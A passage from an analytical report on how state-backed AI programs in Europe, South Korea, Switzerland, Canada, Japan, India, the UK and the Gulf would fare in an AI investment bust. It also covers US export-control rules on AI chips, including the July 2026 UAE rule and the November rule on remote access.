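Mistral could then fall back on revenue. It says that more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, use its technology for important work. A bank or an aircraft maker could keep paying through an AI bust if the models were saving it money. ASML is a less certain customer for the same reason that it is a less certain investor. Government contracts would probably last longest, because worries about dependence on America wouldn't end with the boom.

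Mistral has also announced a partnership with Humain. Any income from it would ultimately depend on the Saudi state, whose budget relies on oil. The deal would therefore help Mistral if venture capitalists pulled back, but less so if oil prices also fell.

If capital markets closed, Mistral could probably keep its existing customers and go on improving its models for a year or two, but it would have trouble paying for much larger training runs. Mistral says it wants the new funding round to increase its computing capacity for training, and the private investors who supply that money would be the hardest to persuade to invest.

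### Less exposed or more exposed

Europe arguably has less to lose than America or the Gulf. It has built little, and by early December 2026 EuroHPC JU had not chosen any gigafactories, so nobody has paid boom prices for their chips. If chip prices fell by half before the winning bidders placed their orders, about €15 billion would equip all seven sites at full size. Governments would pay about €5 billion of that under the present rules. The remaining €10 billion is half the private money the EU had hoped for, so the whole plan could go ahead without the other half.

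This is the second-mover advantage that Bego describes, in which Europe would benefit from having moved slowly. That would happen only if chip prices fell before the builders placed their orders and investors were still willing to risk €10 billion on AI data centers just after losing money on them. Banks would also have to lend against government contracts, and enough customers would have to want the chips when the sites open in 2028.

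The opposite view is that Europe is more exposed, because its largest project needs private money for about two thirds of the equipment and nearly all of the upfront cost. The Gulf's main AI companies can turn to an owner with oil revenue, while a gigafactory has only its shareholders and its bank. No government has promised to step in for Mistral or the medium sites.

Both views are partly right, since one concerns losses and the other concerns growth. European taxpayers would lose very little in a bust because they have paid for very little. To gain frontier share, however, a country has to keep adding compute while others stop, and here the second view is more convincing. The 19 AI factories would keep running, and with luck several gigafactories would open at their phase 1 size. Expanding to 600,000 chips would require a bust that lowered chip prices without scaring off the expected buyers.

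European governments could change this. Replacing €10 billion of missing private money would cost less than 3% of what EU countries spent on defense in 2025, and they could spread the cost over several years. But they would have to agree on it during a slump, and even in November 2026, when the economy was still growing, some governments needed three more months to find €100 million.

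## State-backed programs in South Korea, Japan, India, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Six other countries fund AI in different ways, so their exposure to a private investment bust varies widely. Switzerland's program needs no investors, while Canada has put its largest sum into one company that depends on them. South Korea's program is cheap enough to continue through almost any downturn, but the country's economy relies heavily on selling chips to the AI industry.

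The table gives each country's main scheme. Nearly all the sums are announced ceilings or plans, and much of the money hasn't been spent.

| Country | What the government pays for | Public money | Who builds the model | Chips | Leading model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Chips on loan to competing teams | About ₩530 billion ($380 million) | Companies | Nvidia B200 | Motif 3 |
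| Japan | Computing subsidies, support for a new national developer | About ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years | Companies | Mostly Nvidia | PLaMo |
| India | Cheap computing time and grants | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years | Startups and universities | Mostly Nvidia, in private data centers | Sarvam 105B |
| Canada | Shares in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) | Cohere | Mostly rented | Command |
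| Switzerland | A public supercomputer and researchers | CHF 20 million ($25 million), plus the computer | Universities | Nvidia GH200 | Apertus 70B |
| United Kingdom | Public supercomputers, stakes in AI companies | Up to £1.5 billion ($2 billion) | No national model | Mostly Nvidia | None |

The best independent measure is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that combines results from several tests into one score. In August 2026 South Korea's Motif 3 scored 47, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Google DeepMind is in London, but its models count as American because Alphabet owns it. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so scores from August aren't comparable with those from late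 2026.

### South Korea's contest

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. The teams must develop their own models rather than adapt foreign ones. The ministry lends them chips, judges their models about every six months, and drops the weakest until two teams remain.

The ministry made its first cut in January 2026, dropping two teams. One was led by the AI company of the game developer NC, and the other by Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company. The ministry decided that Naver had broken the independence rule by using a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it held an extra selection round and gave the vacant place to Motif Technologies, a startup.

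The second round was scored out of 100 points. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists the top team in each part.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Tests by a Korean public agency | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
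| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

On August 18 the ministry eliminated Motif, a startup whose model had the highest score on the international index. The news site iNews24 reported scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. Upstage, also a startup, went through without winning any of the five parts, and LG went through with the lowest index score.

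This could happen because a 16-point lead on the index, the gap between Motif and LG, was worth only about 4 points in the contest. The two user panels together separated the best and worst teams by 5 points, enough to cancel that lead. The vice minister for science said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and practical application. Its license is unlikely to have helped. The test version of Motif 3 barred commercial use without written permission, while LG and SK Telecom let companies use and modify their models freely, according to 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*.

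These rules are sensible for finding a model that Korean companies and ministries will use, but odd for a race to the frontier. Of Bego's three races, the ministry announced the one for the most advanced AI, yet it gave 40 of the 100 points to diffusion and application (25 from the user panels and 15 from the experts for expected impact), as many as to all the benchmark tests.

The final round will select two winners from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected decision date, while *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026) gives the end of 2026.

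#### How many chips the teams get

The ministry promised about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Both figures seem to be per team, because Motif alone had more than 700. If so, each team would get more chips mainly because there are now three teams instead of four, and the total would fall slightly, from about 3,070 to about 3,000.

At the late November market rent of $9.52 an hour per chip, 3,000 B200s would cost about $125 million for half a year. Motif made good use of its share. In 서 (2026), *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*, the company says about 30 developers worked for five months on a preview version that scored 44. The account of the work is Motif's own, but the score is independent and suggests that a state can get a respectable model for very little money. The model is still some way behind the best, even among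 free models. The finished Motif 3 scored 47 in August, but Willison (2026) noted that month that Qwen 3.8, a small Chinese model that can run on a single chip, had scored 52.

LG's research chief doubts that small models can close the gap with the largest technology companies, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026). The ministry seems to have doubts about its own contest too, since it is discussing a separate program for frontier-level models that could absorb or replace it. By August, the ministry had announced no budget or number of chips for the new program.

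#### What a bust would do to South Korea

The contest hardly depends on private AI investment. Its budget is less than 0.1% of the South Korean government's annual spending, and the ministry could keep lending chips it already has. The teams pay much of the remaining costs. LG and SK Telecom belong to large conglomerates, but Upstage has relied on venture capital and would be the first to struggle if private investment fell.

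Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korean exports in 2025, and the share rose in 2026 as AI companies bought more memory. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory in Nvidia's AI chips, belongs to the same group as SK Telecom. If American companies stopped building data centers, SK Hynix and Samsung would sell less, the government would collect less tax, and SK Telecom's parent would have less money for a language model.

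South Korea could therefore keep the contest going in a bust, but would find it much harder to start the larger program that a serious attempt at the frontier requires. Its main source of extra income would certainly fall along with the AI industry, whereas the Gulf's oil income might not.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed the Apertus family of language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and models with more of them are usually more capable and cost more to run.

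The universities trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips. The government had bought Alps for science in general, including weather forecasting, so the AI researchers didn't have to raise money for chips. The wider Swiss AI Initiative received about CHF 20 million from the public body that funds the two universities, along with millions of hours of computing time.

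This makes the cost of Apertus hard to compare with that of a company's model. The developers' technical report estimates that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A startup renting those 8.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2.50 each would pay about $22 million. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs the Swiss only about $750,000. Other scientists also couldn't use the chips during those 90 days, but nobody had to pay a bill for that time or promise investors a return.

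Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or data preparation. A company would also have to pay to serve its model to customers. Apertus's developers avoid that expense because they publish the model for others to run.

#### More than open weights

The four South Korean teams published their models' weights, meaning the trained parameters, but an outsider can't reconstruct how a model was trained from its weights alone. Switzerland's Apertus team also published its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model, so another university could in principle repeat the training or resume it from any of those versions. If Switzerland stopped paying, the work would remain usable, whereas a failed company's unpublished data and methods might end up with its creditors.

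The team also accepted limits that most companies don't. It left out material from websites whose owners ask AI crawlers to stay away, including older copies of those sites. It also changed the training method so that the model would memorize less of its source text. About 40% of the model's 15 trillion training tokens (pieces of words) were in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

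These choices suit a public administration that worries about copyright and privacy. They probably reduced performance somewhat, though the small scale of the training matters more. In the developers' own tests of general language ability, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged 67.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, then over a year old, averaged 67.3%, and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen 2.5 averaged 69.8%. Apertus had caught up with good open models from 2024 but was still behind the best models of 2025.

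Switzerland's program is the least dependent of the six on private AI investment, because it has no shareholders who can withdraw or tenants who can default. A bust might even help if it made the successor to the Alps supercomputer cheaper or led researchers to leave American companies for Zurich. The program's weakness is its small scale. A parliament that buys one supercomputer for all of science every several years won't buy a hundred thousand chips for one model, even if prices fall.

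### Canada's stake in Cohere

Canada is backing Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. In December 2024, Ottawa promised it up to C$240 million toward computing capacity. On October 29, 2026, the government announced that it would buy up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said such stakes are part of a strategy to keep leading AI companies from leaving the country (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*).

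Ottawa will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress as it goes. In return, Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The minimum infrastructure commitment is slightly more than the most the government will pay for Cohere's shares.

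Cohere wants to raise up to C$7 billion, so Ottawa would supply less than a quarter of the round and own at most about 4.5% of the company, which is valued at C$35.7 billion. Schwarz Group, a German retailer, is leading the round, and Nvidia is taking part. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that Cohere wouldn't disclose how much investors have already committed, but that its finance chief said the first part of the round included "most of it".

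Cohere, like Mistral, was lucky with its timing, since it completed that first part a week before the worst of November's selling. It has 300 customers, including two of Canada's largest banks, and says its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in a year. It could probably get through a mild repricing without trouble.

A closure of capital markets would be harder for Canada to manage. Paying in stages protects taxpayers if Cohere breaks its promises, but a company that can't raise private money is also likely to hire fewer people and build less. Ottawa would then have to either withhold its next payment when Cohere most needed it or pay a company that had missed its targets. Paying would be awkward to defend because the government calls the purchase a commercial investment. Canada's program therefore depends on private AI investment more than the other five countries' programs do,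 although the government could replace some of that investment.

#### Fifty megawatts in Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 Cohere agreed to get some of its computing capacity from Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts for Cohere's next generation of models, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* says the capacity should go live by the end of 2027. The companies also plan to work together on models for businesses and governments.

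Fifty megawatts is a lot for a company of Cohere's size. At the ratio of power to chips in the EU's gigafactory tender, it would power about 33,000 H100 equivalents, not far below the 40,000 that a large gigafactory would start with. Cohere also rents chips from private suppliers. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* describes a five-year contract worth about $105 million a year.

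Canada funds Cohere so that Canadians won't have to rely on foreign AI, but Cohere plans to develop its models in a data center owned by the Saudi government. Customers can run the finished models on computers in Canada, so the plan doesn't give Saudi Arabia control of a bank's data, for example. However, Cohere's next model would depend on Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company, finishing the data center, and on the US government allowing the chips into Saudi Arabia.

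Humain has yet to show that it can pay for everything it has promised. The loan it signed in November for AI chips would equip about 25 megawatts of capacity, half of what it owes Cohere, although it can also draw on Aramco's cash. The Saudi state has an interest in both companies through Aramco, which owns 49% of Humain and whose venture capital fund, Prosperity7, is a shareholder in Cohere.

Trouble in either program could hurt the other. If investors abandoned AI, Cohere might not be able to pay for 50 megawatts, and Humain would lose a tenant. If oil prices collapsed, Humain might delay the site, and Cohere would have too few chips even though Canada had kept its promises. A deep bust could cause a recession, in which both might happen at once. If oil prices were high, Humain could afford to offer Cohere better terms while private cloud companies were failing.

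The agreement could also lead to double counting in measures of frontier share, because both governments can describe the same 50 megawatts as part of their national AI effort. The capacity should count once, as Saudi compute that a Canadian developer uses.

Similar ties are becoming more common. Mistral's partnership with Humain also covers infrastructure and models. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration*, reports that the Cohere deal followed announcements by the UAE and Qatar of investments in Canada. If several state-backed developers come to rely on the same few Gulf sites, a fall in oil prices could hurt programs in countries that export little oil.

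### Japan, India and the United Kingdom

**Japan** has paid part of the computing costs of domestic developers since 2024, through an economy ministry scheme called GENIAC. Recipients include Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that makes the PLaMo models. A public research institute also runs ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer with about 6,100 Nvidia H200 chips. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much bigger plan to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years to help a new company build a model with a trillion parameters.

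The public part of that money comes from the national budget, so it doesn't depend on AI investors. The private part may depend on them heavily. The newspapers named SoftBank as a leading partner in the new company, and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A crash in OpenAI's value would hurt Japan's national champion through SoftBank, before the new company had trained many models.

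**India** approved its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. The largest part of the budget, about ₹46 billion, is for computing capacity. Most of the chips belong to private data center companies, which the government pays to offer them cheaply to researchers and startups. By late 2025, about 38,000 chips were available at an average of less than a dollar an hour. Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, got 4,096 H100s for several months and in February 2026 introduced a 105-billion-parameter model focused on Indian languages.

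India's subsidies come from taxes, but they work only if private companies keep buying chips to rent out. If demand for AI collapsed, those companies would be glad to have the government as a customer, and its money would buy more hours on their chips. If the companies couldn't borrow, India would have to keep using aging chips or start buying its own. Sarvam and its rivals also need venture capital to pay their staff.

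**The United Kingdom** is funding public computing and AI startups rather than a national frontier model. It paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,450 Nvidia GH200 chips, and in 2025 promised up to £1 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Researchers could keep using the public machines during a bust, but the startups would still need private co-investors, and the government is relying on private companies to build the larger data centers it wants in its "AI growth zones." DeepMind, Britain's strongest developer, would depend on Google's income and on decisions made in California.

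### Whether these countries can pool their efforts

Each of these programs is too small to train a leading model alone, so some proposals, such as Joshi's "third stack", would combine them. The pooling efforts that have progressed furthest are those that require the least from governments.

European countries already share supercomputers through EuroHPC JU, which Britain joined in 2024. But EuroHPC JU divides computing time among many research projects and doesn't give one team control of all the machines for a single training run.

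Canada's Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German developer of AI for governments and industry, signed an agreement in 2026 to combine into one supplier with headquarters in Berlin and Toronto. Schwarz Group, a German retailer, had invested in Aleph Alpha before it backed Cohere, so the two countries' programs now share an important private investor. Combining saves them from developing two similar products, but Schwarz's view of AI now affects both programs.

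Cooperation between governments has produced less. Canada and Germany announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance in early 2026, but it is a promise to cooperate, with no budget close to the cost of a frontier model. None of the six governments appears to have agreed to pay into a common fund for one model, or to let a foreign team use most of its chips for months.

Pooling all the computing power these countries have now would achieve less than supporters might hope. If Switzerland, Britain and Japan contributed Alps, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0, and South Korea contributed the 3,000 B200 chips in its contest, the total would be about 29,000 H100 equivalents across four countries. This counts each B200 as a little over two H100s and each chip in the three supercomputers as roughly one. The total is somewhat less than Humain has promised to Cohere, and every weather forecaster, physicist and competing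 AI team using these machines would have to stop work to free up the chips.

A joint program would therefore have to buy new chips, and a bust could make them affordable. The ¥1 trillion that Japan is considering, the full Canadian stake and Britain's £1.5 billion total about $9.5 billion, around twice the cost of an average gigafactory. The governments would first have to agree on where to put the site, which company or university would train the model, and who would control it afterwards. South Korea went through two rounds of judging and a dispute about the rules just to choose among its own companies.

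## Dependence on American chips and permission

A government that keeps its AI budget through a bust still needs chips, and American companies design nearly all of the best ones. The US government therefore decides how many chips some state-backed programs can buy, and sometimes who may use them. European countries can currently buy them without a license. The UAE won unusually generous terms in July 2026, but its own AI companies lose them on April 6, 2027, unless they become American or the US government agrees to an extension. Saudi Arabia still needs licenses.

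### How Washington decides who gets a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system. Its decisions depend on four questions.

1. **How powerful is the chip?** BIS measures total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls on data center chips start at 4,800.

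2. **Where is it going?** BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 gets the most favorable treatment. D:4 contains countries that worry Washington because of missile technology, and D:5 those under an American arms embargo, including China. For the most powerful chips, BIS has mainly enforced the license requirement in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

3. **Who will receive it?** A company with its headquarters or its ultimate parent in China needs a license wherever it operates. BIS can also exempt buyers it trusts in a country where everyone else needs a license.

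4. **What will the buyer do with it?** Some uses require a license even if the destination doesn't. Since November 2026, one of them is renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

If a sale needs a license, BIS can refuse it, approve it, or approve it with conditions such as regular reporting. American law also covers chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. BIS kept that rule in November when it scrapped most of an older system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

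American export controls still apply after chips are delivered. If an American company in Riyadh sold its used chips to a Saudi company in the same city, the sale could need its own license. The chips' age makes no difference, because a four-year-old H100 has the same total processing performance as a new one. The secondhand chips that a bust would make cheap are therefore under the same controls as new ones.

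### The July 2026 rule on the UAE

According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE from export control country groups D:3 and D:4 to group A:5 on July 10, 2026. Group A:5 also includes India, South Korea and many European countries. The UAE is an unusual member because the rule's chart lists it in none of the four international export control regimes.

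Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips in the UAE but exempted a list of buyers. Some press reports went too far in suggesting that the UAE could now buy these chips without a license.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips and servers | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies | No license needed | None |
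| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No license needed | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | None |
| MGX | License needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | None given |
| Other companies | License needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The American companies have better terms than G42 and Core42. Their exemption has no end date and also covers other sensitive data center equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras. The law firm Steptoe notes that G42 and Core42 can import only computing equipment under an exemption.

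Emirati state-owned companies don't count as government agencies. The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi research institute that makes the Falcon models, may qualify, depending on how BIS classifies it.

*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) justifies the looser controls by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the war with Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) adds that the rule creates revenue for American technology companies.

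In return for its access, the UAE also reaffirmed a May 2025 promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The White House described this at the time as building or financing American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If Abu Dhabi financed a 1-gigawatt site at home and another in the United States, its spending would expand American computing capacity as much as its own.

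#### The conflict-of-interest charge

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, Emirati officials and entities bought almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for half a billion dollars four days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Before the July rule, the senators had already counted at least 10 policy actions since then that benefited the UAE. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency in 2025 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

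Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, rejected the charge at a congressional hearing in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, he argued that critics were wrong to assume the UAE couldn't otherwise have obtained the technology, because the United States wants to export AI chips. The article adds that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

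Helberg has a point about the early approvals, since Saudi Arabia received permission for the same number of chips in November 2025. His argument is weaker for July, when BIS gave better terms to the UAE alone and promised favorable treatment to one named investment company. Whatever the motive, a later administration or Congress that believes the charge would have a reason to withdraw the terms. BIS could withdraw them quickly, because rules like this one don't require advance notice or public comment.

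### Why G42 is discussing American owners

The July rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. If they apply, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The companies could keep the chips they already have, but they might need a license to buy more.

G42 has made a series of concessions to get American chips. In 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported. When Microsoft invested in G42 the next year, it gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and G42 moved some of its computing to Microsoft's cloud. Even so, in October 2025 Washington approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip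 talks*. G42 got its first approval a month later. By February 2026 it was building a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its computers.

Selling shares seems to be the next concession. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, according to Century, G42 was discussing selling a majority stake, partly to protect its access to chips. The company declined to comment and had made no final decision.

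G42 could also set up a new company in the United States, but that might not be enough, because the July rule doesn't define a US company. In its rules on China, BIS looks at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If it applied that test here, an American subsidiary under Abu Dhabi's control would still count as Emirati.

The Next Web argues that American ownership is the only structure that doesn't need renewing. This is mostly right, but it overstates how permanent the result would be. BIS can also change its list of American companies, and being listed doesn't exempt a company from controls on particular uses and customers.

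If an American company bought a majority of G42, the UAE's AI program would be much less sovereign than it is now. The computers would stay in the UAE and use Emirati electricity, and the government could make guaranteed capacity for its ministries a term of the sale. But the American owner would decide which models to train and whether to build more computing capacity. Most of G42's chips would then count as private, so the sale alone would lower the state share of compute.

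If a bust came before April, G42 would have to sell shares against a deadline while prices were low and many likely buyers were protecting their cash. But its owners could probably afford to refuse a bad offer and go back to applying for licenses. The eight American companies could still bring chips to Abu Dhabi in that case, and the campus might grow as planned while G42 owned a shrinking part of it.

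### Saudi Arabia without A:5 status

Saudi Arabia was not in group A:5 as of September 2026, and it remains in D:4. Humain therefore needs a license for its most powerful chips. The November rule reaffirmed the requirement for D:4 countries.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A rack of 72 of these chips uses about 140 kilowatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, so 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Humain's lower target for 2030, 1.9 gigawatts, would take about 27 times as many chips.

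Humain therefore has to apply to Washington repeatedly to grow as planned, and each application gives American officials a chance to add conditions. American tenants such as OpenAI or Amazon would generally also need a license to bring chips into Saudi Arabia, although they don't need one in the UAE.

In a bust, the UAE could be the safer Gulf country for an American company to build in, because the company wouldn't have to wait for a license there. A developer with money for only one Gulf site would probably choose the UAE.

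### Who uses the Gulf's computers

Announcements of Gulf data centers usually give the site's planned size, but they include less about how much is running and who will use it.

| Site | Running or being equipped | Planned | American users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE | First advanced Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, first 200 MW due in 2026 | 1 GW | OpenAI, with Oracle |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Unclear | 4 GW | Mainly cloud companies |
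| Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco | AMD systems live by August 2026, size unclear | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Luma AI, first 100 MW |
| Humain's site for xAI | Unclear | 500 MW | xAI |

G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Peng Xiao said in January that the first chip deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, according to The Next Web. At 2 kilowatts per chip, G42's 35,000 chips would use only about a third of that capacity, so the remaining chips would have to come from later approvals or from American companies' own imports.

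The longer-term plan also favors American companies. The UAE's agreement with Washington would let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, enough for about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42 might also rent part of its share to foreign customers.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (the H100's predecessor) in the UAE and licenses for 60,400 more. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP), slightly more than the capacity of JUPITER, the largest of the EU's AI factories. Microsoft uses the chips to offer customers open models and models from American developers.

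Humain has fewer chips in place, but its plans also favor American customers. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that AMD's chips were serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Luma AI, a California company that makes video models, agreed in 2025 to take the first 100 megawatts of Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco. This agreement and the site for xAI reserve 600 megawatts for two American developers, a fifth of the 3 gigawatts that Humain's owners want by 2030. Those 600 megawatts exceed the total capacity of Saudi Arabia's data centers at the start of 2026.

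The Gulf's share of frontier computing depends on whether chips are counted by location, ownership or use. If G42 and its American partners installed all 500,000 chips in a year, all of them would be in the UAE but only 100,000 would be Emirati-owned. An Emirati developer could be training its own models on even fewer. Only that last count is much help in judging whether a state-backed program is catching up at the frontier.

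A bust could change this division if American tenants gave up their capacity. G42 could take over a tenant's chips without a license until April 2027, but probably not afterwards unless it had become an American company. Humain would need a license for such a transfer even before that date.

### Renting to Chinese companies

Critics of chip exports to the Gulf worry more about rental than smuggling, because a Chinese developer could use Nvidia chips in an Abu Dhabi data center remotely, without owning them. This was generally legal until November 2026. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

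Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought advanced Nvidia chips without the required licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that the license requirement also covered such subsidiaries.

G42 replies that it has "gold-standard" security against diversion. Helberg told Congress that, as far as he knew after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties to China. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. The monitoring system is a better answer than these assurances because American officials can use it to check for themselves, though it would show them only the sites that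 G42 owns.

The November rule replaced some of this trust with legal requirements. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that rents a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and it also covers an operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

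The limit is 12 million TPP. An H100 has 15,800 TPP, so the limit equals about 760 of them, which need roughly 1 megawatt. Connected sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Systems that choose which products or posts to show people on online shops and social media are exempt.

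G42 can buy chips freely, but the new limit still applies to it. The limit is one of BIS's controls on particular uses, and being on the July rule's list doesn't exempt G42 from those controls. BIS also threatens to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, so a careless operator in Abu Dhabi could endanger the UAE's A:5 status.

The same rule began requiring a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks diversion is likely. No Gulf state is among them. American companies are exempt in those five countries if certain reports are filed, which again gives foreign governments a reason to let Americans own the chips.

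For Gulf landlords, the rule would matter most in a bust. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and would be obvious replacements for American tenants who stopped paying. But if half of a 200-megawatt site stood empty, the operator could rent only about 1 megawatt of it to Chinese companies without a license. It would have to fill the other 99 with local or other foreign customers when few companies were looking for space.

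### Europe's chips and clouds

European governments face no comparable limit on chip purchases, but their access still depends on American policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have restricted chip exports to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. The Trump administration never enforced it, and BIS formally withdrew it in the November rule, which removed the planned limits on Polish buyers even though nothing had changed in Poland.

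Europe has some leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. If Washington cut off European chip buyers, European governments could in principle restrict exports of those machines. Doing so would hurt ASML and the factories that supply Europe's own chips, so the threat is useful mainly as a deterrent. It would also weaken in a bust, when chip makers would postpone new factories and order fewer machines.

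Dependence on American clouds is more immediate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, while European providers had about 15%, according to Synergy Research Group. A government that owns its chips can keep using them during a dispute with Washington, even if it can't buy replacements. If it rents from an American cloud company, it could in one day lose both its computing power and the software built on it.

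The Gulf also has this problem. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud project in Saudi Arabia was due to launch in 2026. A local site brings the data closer, but Amazon still runs the service.

A bust probably wouldn't interrupt these services. The three companies have enough income to keep their existing data centers open, and cloud customers pay from the first day. The companies would be more likely to postpone new sites in Europe, which could leave room for local providers. But those providers tend to be smaller and to rely more on borrowing, so they might be unable to expand. European ministries could even become more dependent on American clouds if their local supplier failed first.

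### What a bust would do to chip supply

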